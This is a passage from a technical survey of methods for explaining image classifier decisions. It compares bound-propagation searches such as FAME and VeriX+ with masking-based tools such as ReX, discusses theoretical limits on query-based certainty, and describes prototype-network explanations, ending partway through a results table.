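Let n be the number of pixels. The first round computes bounds for up to n values of m, and every later round computes fewer, because each successful round frees at least one pixel. The single-pixel tests follow the same pattern, and Boumazouza and colleagues show that they need at most n(n + 1)/2 bound calculations. Including the batch rounds raises the limit only to n(n + 1)/2 + n, because the next stage does not test pixels that the previous one freed.

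An MNIST image requires at most 308,504 calculations, each of which takes polynomial time. The greedy rule adds little more work than sorting the pixels, so FAME with this rule takes polynomial time overall.

FAME's advantage over deletion search with the same bounds is that it can choose each batch based on current bounds, and a GPU can run its calculations for different values of m in parallel because they are independent. Its worst-case count isn't lower, since deletion search needs only 784 calculations.

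### Minimal relative to a relaxation

Boumazouza and colleagues call a set an *abstract minimal explanation* if CROWN can prove it sufficient but can no longer do so after any single pixel is removed. The verifier-optimal explanations of De Palma and colleagues must meet the same requirement, but with whatever verifier the search uses in place of CROWN.

A sufficient set of pixels stays sufficient when more pixels are added, so subset-minimality can be tested by removing one pixel at a time. But CROWN may fail to prove the larger set sufficient even when it can prove the smaller one. Adding pixels to the set shrinks the input region that CROWN has to bound. *Solving Probabilistic Verification Problems of Neural Networks using Branch and Bound* (2024) explains that interval bounds can only tighten when the region shrinks, whereas CROWN's can loosen because it may choose different lines to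 bound the activation functions.

A fourth pixel is enough to show the effect. Let the score be

s = x₁ + ReLU(x₂ + x₃ + x₄ − 2) − 0.5,

and let every pixel of the image be 1. If pixels 1 and 4 are fixed, the input of the ReLU ranges from −1 to 1. Zhang and colleagues' rule sets α to 1, the lowest score is −0.5, and the check is undecided. If only pixel 1 is fixed, the input ranges from −2 to 1. The rule now sets α to 0, and the lowest score is 0.5. CROWN can therefore prove that {1} is sufficient but not that the larger set {1, 4} is.

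Deletion search with CROWN, trying pixels in the order 2, 3, 4, 1, frees only pixel 2 and ends with {1, 3, 4}. This set is an abstract minimal explanation because CROWN cannot prove that any single one of its pixels can be removed, but it has three times as many pixels as {1}. A batch certificate computed with all four pixels free leaves only {1}, because it uses α = 0 and frees pixels 2, 3 and 4 together.

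Boumazouza and colleagues acknowledge that single-pixel tests can miss such batches, but their example cannot occur as they describe it. In it, two pixels each push Φ above 0 when added alone, but together bring it to 0 or below. That would require a negative cᵢⱼ, and by definition cᵢⱼ is never negative. The tests can miss such batches only when the bounds are recalculated, as in the four-pixel network. With intervals they would miss none, and one pass through the pixels would be enough.

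### Greedy selection against MILP

Boumazouza and colleagues tested FAME on four of the 20-ReLU networks from the VeriX+ experiments, with the same values of ε. They took 100 images per dataset and averaged the results over the images for which the network was not robust. They first compared ways of choosing the batch.

| Network | One round, MILP | One round, greedy | Repeated rounds, MILP | Repeated rounds, greedy |
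|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, FC | 441 pixels, 4.4 s | 448 pixels, 0.35 s | 230 pixels, 14.3 s | 225 pixels, 8.8 s |
| MNIST, CNN | 181 pixels, 5.6 s | 190 pixels, 0.51 s | 125 pixels, 12.4 s | 122 pixels, 5.6 s |
| GTSRB, FC | 237 pixels, 9.7 s | 243 pixels, 0.97 s | 332 pixels, 12.3 s | 333 pixels, 5.3 s |
| GTSRB, CNN | 373 pixels, 12.5 s | 379 pixels, 1.35 s | 322 pixels, 17.6 s | 322 pixels, 7.4 s |

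In a single round, the greedy rule was about 9 to 12 times as fast as the MILP solver, and its explanations were at most about 9 pixels larger on average. Over repeated rounds, it was only 1.6 to 2.4 times as fast, but its explanations on MNIST were slightly smaller. This can happen because the MILP solver finds the largest batch in each round, which may not be the best start for later rounds.

Repeating the rounds halved the size of the explanations for the fully connected MNIST network and reduced it by 36% for the convolutional one. Without the limit on the number of varying pixels, FAME's explanations tended to be about as large as those of VeriX+, or larger.

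In the GTSRB-FC row, the average explanation grows from 243 pixels to 333. This is puzzling, because later rounds can only free more pixels, so explanations should never grow. The two averages probably cover different images or settings.

### FAME against VeriX+

The second comparison is with VeriX+, which calls the complete verifier Marabou. Boumazouza and colleagues also combined FAME with VeriX+. After FAME finishes, a fast attack searches for a counterexample for each remaining pixel by moving the free pixels as far as allowed in the direction the gradient indicates. If the attack succeeds, the pixel has to stay in the explanation. VeriX+ then checks the other pixels, which the table lists as "undecided".

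| Network | VeriX+ alone | FAME alone | Undecided after the attack | FAME, then VeriX+ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, FC | 280 pixels, 13.9 s | 225 pixels, 8.8 s | 44 | 224 pixels, 13.7 s |
| MNIST, CNN | 160 pixels, 56.7 s | 122 pixels, 5.6 s | 104 | 114 pixels, 33.8 s |
| GTSRB, FC | 313 pixels, 56.2 s | 333 pixels, 5.3 s | 12 | 333 pixels, 9.3 s |
| GTSRB, CNN | 338 pixels, 185.0 s | 322 pixels, 7.4 s | 220 | 322 pixels, 138.1 s |

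FAME alone was between 1.6 and 25 times as fast as VeriX+ and returned smaller explanations on three of the four networks. Its size advantage on MNIST is less certain, because FAME's explanations are larger than those Wu and colleagues reported in their VeriX+ paper. They gave averages of 180 and 101 pixels for the two MNIST networks at the same ε, well below the 280 and 160 measured for VeriX+ here.

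An explanation without a minimality guarantee can be smaller than a subset-minimal one, because subset-minimality only means that no pixels can be removed from that particular set if it is to remain an explanation. For the earlier perceptron with 784 pixels, pixel 1 and one unnecessary pixel form a non-minimal explanation of two pixels, while deletion search usually returns a subset-minimal one of 78.

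On GTSRB-CNN, FAME's explanations averaged 322 pixels and VeriX+'s averaged 338. Running VeriX+ on FAME's explanations removed no more pixels, so they appear to have been subset-minimal already. The 16-pixel difference comes from which pixels each search freed first.

The same reasoning applies to GTSRB-FC, where FAME's explanations were 19 pixels larger. Boumazouza and colleagues attribute larger sets to cases where the batch step finds no pixels to free and FAME relies on single-pixel tests with CROWN, which is weaker than Marabou. But VeriX+ removed less than a tenth of a pixel per image from these sets, so few of their pixels were superfluous. FAME must have freed pixels early that led it to a larger subset-minimal set.

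The paper reports the number of undecided pixels as the "distance to minimality", although it is an upper limit on that distance. On the convolutional MNIST network, 104 pixels were undecided, and VeriX+ could remove about 9. On the fully connected network, VeriX+ removed fewer than one of 44. At these distances, on networks this small, CROWN seems to miss very few removable pixels. An exact check of the undecided pixels can still take most of the total time. On GTSRB-CNN, it added 131 seconds and left the explanations unchanged.

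### A deeper network

Boumazouza and colleagues also ran FAME on ResNet-2B, a CIFAR-10 network with five convolutional and two fully connected layers, trained to resist adversarial examples. They used 100 images, ε = 2/255 and a data-centre GPU. VeriX+ with Marabou timed out or ran out of memory every time.

A single round of FAME freed an average of 5.5 of the 1,024 pixels in 51 seconds. Repeated rounds took 32 minutes and freed 476, leaving an explanation of 548 pixels. The greedy rule again nearly matched the MILP solver, which freed 478. The first bounds were loose here, and the limit on m and the repeated tightening accounted for nearly all of the freed pixels.

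For the full method, including the single-pixel tests, the paper reports an average of only 241 freed pixels, which leaves an explanation of 783. The single-pixel tests can only free more pixels, so they cannot account for the drop from 476. The final safety checks mentioned in the paper may have put pixels back. The paper also describes the 241 average as covering the full dataset, so the 476 may cover fewer images. Until the drop is explained, 241 is the safer figure to cite.

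The 241 freed pixels are more than any complete method freed on this network. But the explanation still covers three quarters of the photograph, so it conveys little about why the network chose its class, and nobody knows how many of its pixels are superfluous. Boumazouza and colleagues attribute the explanation's size to CROWN's loose bounds on deep networks and expect α-CROWN to help.

### How bounds loosen with depth and distance

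Mao and colleagues prove that interval bounds on linear networks with random initial weights loosen exponentially with depth but only polynomially with width. For example, suppose a layer turns p and q, each between −r and r, into p + q and p − q. Two such layers give 2p and 2q, which reach at most 2r, but interval bounds give 4r. After ten layers, the true limit is 32r and the interval bound is 1,024r. CROWN makes no error here because it multiplies the layers together before computing the worst case. Its errors come from unstable ReLUs, and they affect the ranges computed for every later layer and the lines based on those ranges.

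Mao and colleagues found that networks trained on interval bounds have much tighter bounds but lower accuracy.

A larger ε also loosens the bounds. In the three-pixel network, {1} is sufficient at every distance. With pixels 2 and 3 free and the line y ≥ h, CROWN's lower bound on the score is 1.5 − 2ε, so the proof fails once ε reaches 0.75, even though the true minimum never falls below 0.5. Explanations also grow with ε because more counterexamples come within range, and an explanation's size does not show whether these counterexamples or the looser bounds made it larger.

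### What is lost without minimality

The missing guarantee matters little to someone who only needs to know which pixels can safely change. The search frees a pixel only after proving that doing so is safe, so a loose bound can only shorten the list of freed pixels.

It matters more to someone who wants to know what the decision depended on. Every pixel in a subset-minimal explanation has a counterexample, but bound propagation may also keep pixels that have none, and the explanation doesn't show which ones they are. Running an attack afterwards, as in the combined method, identifies some of the necessary pixels with little computation. But on GTSRB-CNN, the attack left 220 of 322 pixels undecided, and the exact check then found all 220 necessary.

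Explanation sizes also become harder to compare. Boumazouza and colleagues treat size as the only measure of quality among explanations proved sufficient, which is reasonable for two explanations of the same decision at the same ε. But when the explanations come from different networks, the larger one may only mean that its network is harder to bound. The same problem could affect Wu and colleagues' finding that misclassified digits have larger explanations, if bounds tend to be looser on those images.

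## Searching by testing masked images

Bound propagation requires the network's weights, and on large networks its bounds are often too loose to free many pixels. A masking test replaces the unselected pixels with a chosen *mask value* and runs the network once. It requires only the network's output, so it works on networks of any size and on those whose weights are secret. But a set of pixels that passes the test may still not be a sufficient explanation.

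### How ReX picks pixels

A photograph of 224 by 224 pixels has far too many subsets of pixels to test them all. *Causal Explanations for Image Classifiers* (Chockler, Kelly and colleagues, 2026) presents ReX, a tool that starts with large regions and subdivides the ones that matter.

1. Cut the image at random into four rectangular parts.
2. Keep each combination of parts in turn, mask the others, and run the network. Four parts have 15 non-empty combinations, and the answer for the whole image is already known, so this takes 14 runs.
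3. Give each part a score, called its *responsibility*. This is 1 divided by the number of parts in the smallest explanation that contains it, where an explanation is a combination that passes and has no smaller passing combination inside it. A part that passes alone scores 1, two parts that pass only together score ½ each, and a part that belongs to no explanation scores 0.
4. Take the passing combination with the smallest area and cut each of its parts into four, one part at a time, while the other parts in the combination keep their actual values. Repeat the tests on the new pieces. Stop when a piece has fewer than 10 pixels or all four pieces score the same.
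5. Spread each piece's score evenly over its pixels. Do all of this for 20 random starting partitions and average the results.
6. Start from a fully masked image and restore pixels in order of their average score, highest first, until the original class returns. The restored pixels are the explanation.

A single partition can be uninformative. If the object is in the middle of the image and the network needs a piece of it from every quarter, all four quarters score the same and the search stops immediately. For a photograph of a bus with a person in front of it, the scores after one partition mark only a rough area. After 100 partitions, they peak at the rear tyre, and the network still classifies the image as "bus" when everything except the tyre is masked.

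The three-pixel network has score x₁ + ReLU(x₂ + x₃ − 1) − 0.5. For the image (1, 1, 1), with each pixel as a part and a mask value of 0, the explanations are {1} and {2, 3}. Pixel 1 therefore scores 1, and pixels 2 and 3 score ½ each. Step 6 restores pixel 1 first and stops with {1}.

The paper's pseudocode uses a different formula, 1/(k + 1), where k is the smallest number of other parts that must be masked before masking this one changes the class. Here k is 1 for every pixel, so all three score ½. If the tie is broken so that pixel 2 comes first and pixel 1 second, step 6 returns {1, 2}, in which pixel 2 is superfluous. The paper gives an example of two parts that are needed together and score ½ each. This fits the definition in step 3, but the pseudocode's formula would give each part a score of 1.

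Even with exact scores, step 6 guarantees only that the last restored pixel is needed, since the set failed without it. Chockler and colleagues therefore call the results approximately minimal.

### How many runs, and why the scores are approximate

The number of runs is O(2ˢnN), where s is the number of parts in each cut, n is the number of pixels and N is the number of starting partitions. By default, s is 4, so 2ˢ is 16, and N is 20. The count grows only linearly with n because cutting an image into fours until only single pixels remain takes about n/3 cuts.

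For a photograph of 224 by 224 pixels, 2ˢnN is about 16 million runs, but most searches should need far fewer. If a single quarter passes at every stage, seven rounds of cutting reduce the image to pieces of about three pixels. Doing this for all 20 partitions takes roughly 7 × 15 × 20 = 2,100 runs. If step 6 restores one pixel at a time, an explanation that covers 3% of the image then takes about 1,500 more runs.

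With masking tests, the hard part is checking minimality rather than sufficiency. Checking whether a set of pixels passes takes one run of the classifier, but Chockler and colleagues prove that deciding whether a passing set is also minimal is coNP-complete. Unlike formal sufficiency, passing is not monotonic, because adding pixels to a passing set can make it fail. A set of 100 pixels might therefore fail if any one pixel is removed and still contain a set of 40 that passes.

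Exact responsibility is also intractable, because it requires the size of the smallest explanation that contains a given pixel. This is at least as hard as finding m, the smallest number of true variables that can satisfy a logical formula, which is NP-hard even for formulas that hold when all their variables are true. A classifier can encode such a formula using one pixel per variable and one extra pixel. It preserves the class only if the extra pixel is kept and the formula holds when kept pixels count as true and masked ones as false. The smallest explanation then has m + 1 pixels and the extra pixel's responsibility is 1/(m + 1), so computing the responsibility also gives m. ReX avoids this by computing scores for only four parts at a time, which makes the scores depend on where the cuts fall.

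### Beam search and backward selection

*One Explanation is Not Enough* (Shitole, Li and colleagues, 2020) divides the image into a fixed 7-by-7 grid of patches. Its *beam search* starts with the w patches that rank highest on a heatmap, each as a separate set. In each round, it extends every set in 15 ways, each time adding one of the 15 highest-ranked patches not yet in the set. It runs the network on every extended set and keeps the w sets with the highest confidence, which is the probability that the network assigns to the original class. With w = 15, a round takes 225 runs. A set passes when its confidence reaches 90% of the confidence on the full image.

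On the 50,000 validation images of ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, beam search found a passing set of at most 10 patches for about 80% of images. Ten patches cover a fifth of the image. Two heatmap methods achieved this for only about half the images. (The paper's figures for how many non-overlapping explanations an image has conflict. One table gives an average of 1.87, with two as the most common number, while another has 79% of images with only one.)

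In *Generating Part-Based Global Explanations Via Correspondence*, Rathore and Tadepalli (2025) run the same search on *superpixels* (groups of neighbouring pixels that look alike) instead of square patches, and blur the rest of the image. They then match each superpixel to a labelled body part, which turns explanations into rules such as "head, wing and beak".

A set can meet a confidence threshold even when another class scores higher, and ReX would reject such a set. Chockler, Kelly and Kroening (2023), in *Multiple Different Black Box Explanations for Image Classifiers*, found that 94% of the beam-search explanations on ImageNet kept the original class on top at a 90% threshold, but only 2% did at a 1% threshold. Their tool, MultEX, searches ReX's scores for several separate explanations. At the 90% threshold, with the original class required to stay on top, MultEX found more than one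 explanation for 48% of the images, compared with 30% for beam search. Its explanations covered about 8% of the image, compared with 14% for beam search, but it took 15 seconds per image rather than 10. In one photograph, part of a tennis player's shorts was enough for the classifier to output "racket", with slightly higher confidence than for two regions that included part of the racket.

ReX's rule has the opposite weakness, because it ignores confidence. *Sufficient, Necessary and Complete Causal Explanations in Image Classification* (Kelly and Chockler, 2025) gives the example of an image of a washbasin that the network recognises with confidence 0.6. When the network is given only the pixels ReX keeps, its top class is the same, but its confidence is 0.04.

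*Backward selection* removes pixels instead of adding them. In *What made you do this?*, Carter, Mueller and colleagues (2018) start with the whole image and try masking each remaining pixel separately. They permanently mask the one whose loss lowers the classifier's confidence least, and repeat until every pixel is masked. They then restore pixels in reverse order until the confidence reaches a threshold, and call the restored pixels a *sufficient input subset*.

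This method gives a firmer guarantee than ReX does, because masking any single pixel of the result would drop the confidence below the threshold. The search tried every such removal, and even the best one fell below it. Masking two or more pixels together might still keep the confidence high enough. The search continues after the confidence first drops below the threshold, because it can rise again as more pixels are masked.

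The guarantee takes 784 + 783 + … + 1 = 307,720 runs for an MNIST digit, and would take about 1.26 billion for a 224 by 224 pixel photograph. *Overinterpretation reveals image classification model pathologies* (Carter, Jain and colleagues, 2020) uses the gradient to rank all the remaining pixels at once and masks k of them per step. With k = 100, the same photograph takes about 500 gradient calculations. The result still passes the test, but it may be larger, and the method needs access to gradients.

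Carter, Jain and colleagues found that CIFAR-10 classifiers stayed at least 99% confident on sets of pixels averaging less than 5% of the image, in which people could not make out the object. These sets were specific to the network that produced them. A ResNet18 classified its own 5% images with 94.8% accuracy, but the accuracy on the same images was only 25.8% for a second ResNet18 trained the same way from a different random start.

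They argue that the pixels carry real statistical signals, because new networks trained only on such images were almost as accurate as networks trained on full ones. This evidence is weaker than it looks, because the first network's prediction determines which pixels remain, so their positions alone could reveal that prediction to the new network.

### ReX on photographs

Chockler and colleagues tested ReX on three ImageNet classifiers, the convolutional networks ResNet50 and ConvNext-Large and the vision transformer ViT. The images came from ImageNet, the photograph collections VOC2012 and ECSSD, and a "Photobombing" set of ImageNet pictures to which they had added patches that did not change the class. They compared ReX with eight heatmap methods. Since a heatmap does not define a set of pixels, they applied step 6 to each heatmap's ranking. The table gives the average share of the image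 that the explanations covered on ImageNet for ReX and five of the heatmap methods.

| Method | ResNet50 | ConvNext-Large | ViT |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReX | 3.3% | 2.9% | 16.9% |
| Grad-CAM | 4.9% | 3.4% | 62.8% |
| LIME | 6.5% | 4.9% | 22.5% |
| RISE | 10.3% | 6.2% | 33.6% |
| Integrated gradients | 40.6% | 34.1% | 47.1% |
| KernelSHAP | 66.9% | 43.6% | 54.8% |

ReX had the smallest average size on every network and every dataset. The typical size of 3% to 5% given in the paper's introduction holds only for the two convolutional networks. On ViT, the averages ranged from 14% to 22%.

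ReX took about 6 seconds per image on one GPU, including the time to extract the explanation. Grad-CAM, which uses the network's internal layers, took about 4 seconds. LIME took about 4 seconds and RISE about 10 just to produce their heatmaps.

In the Photobombing pictures, 97% of ReX's explanation for ResNet50 lay outside the added patch, compared with 85% to 92% for the other methods. On VOC2012, 64% of ReX's explanation lay inside the human-drawn outline of the object, and no other method exceeded 33%. But on ECSSD, ReX reached 62%, slightly behind Grad-CAM (67%) and LIME (65%).

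These results are good evidence that ReX ranks pixels well for passing a masking test, but not that its explanations are formally sufficient, because the experiments judge every method by the test that ReX uses in its search. Explanation size is also a less informative measure here than for FAME or VeriX+, whose explanations are proved sufficient. A set that passes a masking test may be smaller because the mask value happens to favour the class.

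The method runs on networks far too large for any verifier-based search. *I Am Big, You Are Little; I Am Right, You Are Wrong* (Kelly, Chanchal and Blake, 2025) applied ReX to 15 ImageNet classifiers, the largest of which have over a billion parameters. Average explanation size ranged from 5% to 25% of the image.

On all 15 networks, ReX's explanations were larger for misclassified images than for correctly classified ones. Wu and colleagues reported the same for provably sufficient explanations of MNIST digits, where loose bounds might have contributed. Masking tests don't use bounds, so loose bounds can't explain ReX's result. But Carter, Jain and colleagues found that misclassifications often rely on smaller sets of pixels. They required a fixed level of confidence, while ReX only requires the original class to keep the highest score. This difference may explain the disagreement.

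### One completion or all of them

A *completion* is one way of filling in the freed pixels. An explanation is sufficient only if the class stays the same under every allowed completion, but a masking test tries only one. This difference matters more for some mask values than for others, as the image (1, 1, 1) shows.

| Test on the three-pixel network | Sets that pass and contain no smaller passing set |
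|---|---|
| Mask value 0 | {1} and {2, 3} |
| Mask value 0.5 | {1}, {2} and {3} |
| Mask value 1 | the empty set |
| All completions over the whole domain | {1} and {2, 3} |

Mask value 0 gives the right answers because black is the worst case for every pixel here. Mask value 1 reproduces the original image whichever pixels are kept, so even the empty set passes. For the black image (0, 0, 0), whose class is negative, mask value 1 gives the right answers and mask value 0 lets the empty set pass. So even on a network this simple, no single mask value is right for every image.

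For photographs, masked pixels are usually set to 0 *after* preprocessing, which normally subtracts the average colour, so the masked area has roughly that colour rather than black. Carter, Mueller and colleagues prefer the average because they found that masking with zeros affects predictions more. Neither choice works well if the classifier already assigns the class being explained to the fully masked image. ReX then returns the empty set, and backward selection returns nothing. In *Generating Medical Image Counterfactuals using Causal Explanations*, Kelly, Yaacov and colleagues (2026) encounter a related problem with scans classified as "no tumour". Masking can locate the evidence for a tumour, but it is less informative when the class depends on the absence of such evidence.

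A failed masking test proves that a set is insufficient if the mask value is within the allowed range, because the masked image is then a counterexample. Masking tests can never prove that a set is sufficient. Bound propagation can, but it cannot prove that a set is insufficient.

When freed pixels may change by at most a small distance ε, even a failed test usually doesn't show that a set of pixels is insufficient, because the mask value lies outside the allowed range. For example, at ε = 0.4 the empty set is a sufficient explanation for (1, 1, 1), although it fails the test with mask value 0.

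### When causal and abductive explanations coincide

ReX takes its definition of an explanation from the theory of actual causality, which defines whether one event caused another in terms of what would have happened under different circumstances. Kelly and Chockler connect this definition to the formal one. They define a *multi-context* explanation as a minimal set of pixels that keeps the class unchanged in every context from a given collection, where a context specifies the values of the other pixels. If the collection contains every possible context, the multi-context explanations are exactly the abductive (subset-minimal sufficient) explanations over the whole domain.

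The proof is short because the two definitions then state the same condition in different notation. Kelly and Chockler conclude that causal explanations have all the formal properties of logic-based ones and can still be computed for black-box classifiers. But the equivalence holds only when all contexts are considered, and ReX tests its final set in only one, the fully masked background.

(One of their lemmas relates the two kinds of explanation the wrong way round. It states that every multi-context explanation is contained in some single-context one, provided that the masked background is among the contexts. With mask value 0.5, {2, 3} is a multi-context explanation of (1, 1, 1), but the single-context ones are {1}, {2} and {3}. The inclusion holds in the other direction, because a set that passes in every context also passes in the masked one and therefore contains a minimal set that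 does.)

Kelly and Chockler also add a second test to ReX, which masks the candidate pixels and keeps everything else. If the class changes, this single run shows that the candidate pixels include a contrastive explanation, so every sufficient explanation over the whole domain must contain at least one candidate pixel.

If the network were *monotonic*, meaning that raising a pixel's value could never lower the class in some fixed ordering of the classes, two masking tests would be enough to prove that a set of fixed pixels is sufficient. Setting all the freed pixels to their lowest values would produce the lowest class that any completion can produce, and setting them to their highest values would produce the highest. If both runs returned the original class, every other completion would too. Deletion search could then find a subset-minimal explanation of an MNIST digit with at most 1,568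 runs of the network and no solver.

Image classifiers do not behave this way. Kelly and Chockler show that even a weaker property can fail: once the classifier gives the original class, restoring more of the image never changes it. In their example, ResNet50 classifies a small set of pixels from a photograph of a ladybug as "ladybug". When they restore a few more pixels (10 according to the caption, 20 according to the text), the class changes to "eft", a young newt. ResNet50 classifies the full photograph as "ladybug" again.

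### Why certainty takes 2ᵏ queries

Suppose a search can only run the network and look at the class, and each of k freed pixels can be black or white. If the fixed pixels are sufficient, the search can be certain of this only by testing all 2ᵏ completions.

To prove this, suppose that a method reports the set as sufficient after fewer than 2ᵏ queries, all of which returned the original class. At least one completion remains untested. A second network could return a different class for that completion and match the first network on all other inputs. The method would get the same result from every query, so it would wrongly report the set as sufficient for the second network. Choosing each query based on earlier results doesn't help, because all the results are the same.

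Random choices do not help much either. If there is only one counterexample, equally likely to be any of the 2ᵏ completions, q queries find it with probability at most q/2ᵏ. With 100 freed pixels, a computer testing a million images per second would need about 4 × 10¹⁶ years to try every completion. If pixels can also take any value between black and white, no finite number of queries is enough.

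Unlike the hardness results for solvers, this bound does not depend on whether P equals NP. It comes from the restriction to queries, and it applies even to networks that are trivial to analyse given their weights. For example, the single unit ReLU(x₁ + … + xₖ − (k − 1)) outputs 1 when all k pixels are white and 0 for every other black-and-white completion. A network that changes class when this output exceeds ½ has exactly one black-and-white counterexample. A search limited to queries may have to try all 2ᵏ images to find it, even though it is obvious from the weights.

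### What random completions can show

Testing many random completions gives a statistical guarantee. Suppose that at least 1% of completions change the class. The probability that m independent random completions all keep it is then at most 0.99ᵐ, which falls below 5% when m reaches

ln 0.05 / ln 0.99 ≈ 298.1.

If 299 random completions all keep the class, we can say with 95% confidence that fewer than 1% of completions change it, whatever the size of the image. Showing with the same confidence that the rate is below one in a million takes about 3 million classifier runs, all of which must keep the class.

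The 299 completions must be drawn after the search has settled on its final set, because a search that tries many sets on the same samples may select one that passes by luck. If deletion search uses sampling for all 784 checks, each check needs 962 new completions to keep the overall chance of wrongly accepting any set with a failure rate of 1% or more to at most 5%.

Sampling random values for the masked pixels corrects some of the errors that a poor mask value causes. In the three-pixel network, the set {2} passes with mask value 0.5, but giving pixels 1 and 3 random values between 0 and 1 changes the class one time in eight. A few dozen samples would almost certainly reveal this. Sets that pass the sampling test are probabilistic explanations, discussed earlier, and finding the smallest one remains hard.

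A low failure rate does not exclude counterexamples that an attacker could find. With 100 freed black-or-white pixels, 1% of the completions is still about 10²⁸ images. Counterexamples can also be easy to construct even when they are far too rare to find by sampling. Suppose 700 freed pixels can each raise or lower the score by 0.01, and the class changes when the score falls by 2. If each pixel moves up or down at random, the changes mostly cancel, and the score has less than a one-in-a-trillion chance of falling by 2. An attacker can use the gradient to find the harmful direction for every pixel and lower the score by 7 in one step.

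### Are the other completions realistic?

Defenders of masking can reply that most completions are not worth covering. If 700 pixels of a digit image can take any value, nearly all the resulting images look like static, and a classifier's behaviour on static may have little to do with how it recognises digits. Chockler and colleagues argue that explanations are much less intuitive when a set of pixels has to work regardless of the other pixels' values. Wäldchen and colleagues proposed probabilistic explanations for a similar reason.

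Chockler and colleagues also defend masked images as legitimate inputs. They argue that a photograph with something in front of the subject is still a valid photograph, and that covering one region does not change the pixels elsewhere. This is convincing for the Photobombing pictures, where a patch hides part of the scene, but less so for ReX's explanations, which often leave only 3% of the image visible. Kelly, Chanchal and Blake acknowledge that almost every image ReX creates with its default mask value is unlike anything in the training data. They suggest that the size of an explanation partly measures how well a network handles such images.

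The objection to unrealistic images therefore applies to masking as well. A formal check covers all completions, realistic or not, whereas a masking test uses only one, which is almost always unrealistic. A set that passes on a blank background has not been tested on ordinary photographs, although the defenders are right that a counterexample made of static may reveal little about how the network handles them.

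Taking the completions from real pictures can make them more realistic. Kelly and Chockler's definition allows another image to serve as the mask, so a search could place the kept pixels on several hundred photographs from other classes and apply the 299-sample calculation to those. The result would apply to backgrounds that occur in practice, although the seams between the two pictures would still be artificial.

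Formal methods can instead restrict how much the pixels outside the explanation may change. At ε = 0.05, every completion looks almost the same as the original, so the objection about static no longer applies. But such an explanation mainly shows that the classification is stable under small changes, while ReX searches for pixels that produce the class when the rest of the image is masked.

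## Making the problem smaller with coarser features or simpler networks

Almost every method so far explains a given network pixel by pixel. Using regions instead of pixels, or a simpler network, can make the search much smaller. A photograph has thousands of pixels but perhaps a few dozen recognisable regions, and some networks are structured so simply that finding even a minimum explanation takes few checks.

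Larger units may also suit readers better. Soria, Chihani and colleagues, in *Formal Abductive Latent Explanations for Prototype-Based Networks*, argue that single pixels are the wrong level for human readers. People think in terms of beaks and wings, so a reader given a list of 200 pixels has to work out what they have in common. The argument is plausible, but it relies on other researchers' studies of human reasoning, and the paper's experiments measure the size of explanations rather than how well people understand them. Larger units also have a drawback, because a proof about them is only as meaningful as the units are.

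### Bundles of pixels

The simplest larger unit is a *bundle*, a group of related pixels that the search fixes or frees together. Bundles are the same as the superpixels in the masking searches, except that here a verifier checks them. Each pixel in a free bundle can still vary independently, so the pixels in the fixed bundles form an ordinary sufficient explanation, with the full guarantee.

Grouping pixels into bundles changes only what minimality means. Suppose the three-pixel network with score x₁ + ReLU(x₂ + x₃ − 1) − 0.5 is given the image (1, 1, 1), and its pixels are grouped into the bundles {1, 2} and {3}. Fixing {1, 2} is sufficient and fixing {3} is not, so {1, 2} is the minimum explanation in bundles. In pixels it isn't even subset-minimal, because fixing pixel 1 alone is sufficient.

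The parallel search described earlier, which bounds the size of the minimum explanation from above and below, also works on bundles. Its developers tested it on MNIST and Fashion-MNIST, a set of small clothing images, using networks with 40 hidden neurons and the 100 images per dataset on which each network was least confident. All the bundle searches finished within an hour, whereas most of the pixel searches on MNIST had timed out. But the explanations contained more pixels, and the proven limit on how many times larger they could be than the smallest sufficient set of pixels worsened by 352% on MNIST and 39% on Fashion-MNIST.

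Grouping pixels into bundles reduces the number of checks but doesn't make each check easier. A 224 by 224 pixel photograph divided into 50 bundles needs 50 checks instead of 50,176. But even the first check frees about 1,000 pixels at once, and bundling doesn't help if the network is too large for the verifier.

### Prototypes inside the network

Soria and colleagues avoid this limit by explaining the decision in terms of values inside the network. They study networks such as ProtoPNet, which compare parts of an image with *prototypes*, vectors that are taken from training images and are typical of some class. An encoder turns the image into a grid of vectors, often 7 by 7, each describing one region. For each prototype, the network computes its similarity to every region and keeps the highest value, called the prototype's *activation*. Each class score is a weighted sum of the activations.

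ProtoPNet explains a decision by listing a fixed number of the most active prototypes, typically ten. An example with two species of penguin shows how such a list can mislead. (The names are only for the reader, since the network does not label its prototypes.)

| Prototype | Weight for emperor | Weight for royal | Activation, image A | Activation, image B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Emperor beak | 10 | 0 | 1 | 6 |
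| Neck patch | 10 | 0 | 3 | 7 |
| Black back | 7 | 5 | 1 | 1 |
| Royal beak | 0 | 10 | 8 | 8 |
| Yellow crests | 0 | 15 | 2 | 2 |
| **Scores** | | | emperor 47, royal 115 | emperor 137, royal 115 |

The royal beak is the most active prototype in both images, with an activation of 8. The explanation "It has a royal beak" therefore applies to both images, but the network classifies image B as an emperor penguin.

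An *abductive latent explanation* is a set of activations, built up until it proves the class. The simplest version fixes the k highest activations and lets each of the others take any value from 0 up to the lowest fixed one. Because the scores are weighted sums, the worst case is as easy to calculate as for a perceptron. With only the royal beak fixed in image A, the other activations can rise to 8 and the emperor can win. Fixing the neck patch as well, at 3, keeps the others from exceeding 3. In the worst case the emperor then scores 30 + 30 + 21 = 81 and the royal penguin 15 + 80 = 95, so these two activations are sufficient. Although the neck patch is evidence for the emperor, it belongs in the explanation because its low activation limits how strong the remaining evidence for the emperor can be.

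A more detailed version fixes the distances between particular regions and prototypes. If a region's vector is at distance 1 from one prototype, and that prototype is at distance 5 from another, the triangle inequality puts the vector between 4 and 6 away from the second. Knowing the vector's distances to two prototypes narrows its possible positions further, because it must lie where two spheres meet. For prototypes 6 apart and a vector at distance 5 from both, the spheres meet in a ring of radius 4, which a sphere of radius 4 can enclose. The search adds region–prototype pairs until such bounds prove the class, then removes any pair the proof does not need.

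None of this requires a solver or any analysis of the encoder, so the encoder can be very large. But the guarantee is now about activations or distances instead of pixels. It covers every image that produces the stated values, without showing which changes to the image would preserve them. As with FAME, the explanations are minimal relative to the bounds, and the bounds may allow activations that no image produces.

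*Beyond L2* (Soria, Grastien and colleagues, 2026) extends the method to networks that measure similarity in other ways. For networks that compare angles, it replaces spheres with caps on the surface of a sphere. For networks whose prototypes are Gaussian distributions, it rescales the distances. In PIP-Net, each region's similarities to all the prototypes add up to 1, so if one is fixed at 0.8, no other can exceed 0.2. The table shows the average explanation size, in activations or pairs, and the average time to find an explanation.

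| Network and method | Flowers | Cats and dogs | Birds |
|---|---|---|---|
| ProtoPNet, highest activations | 199, 0.3 s | 99, 0.1 s | 314, 1.0 s |
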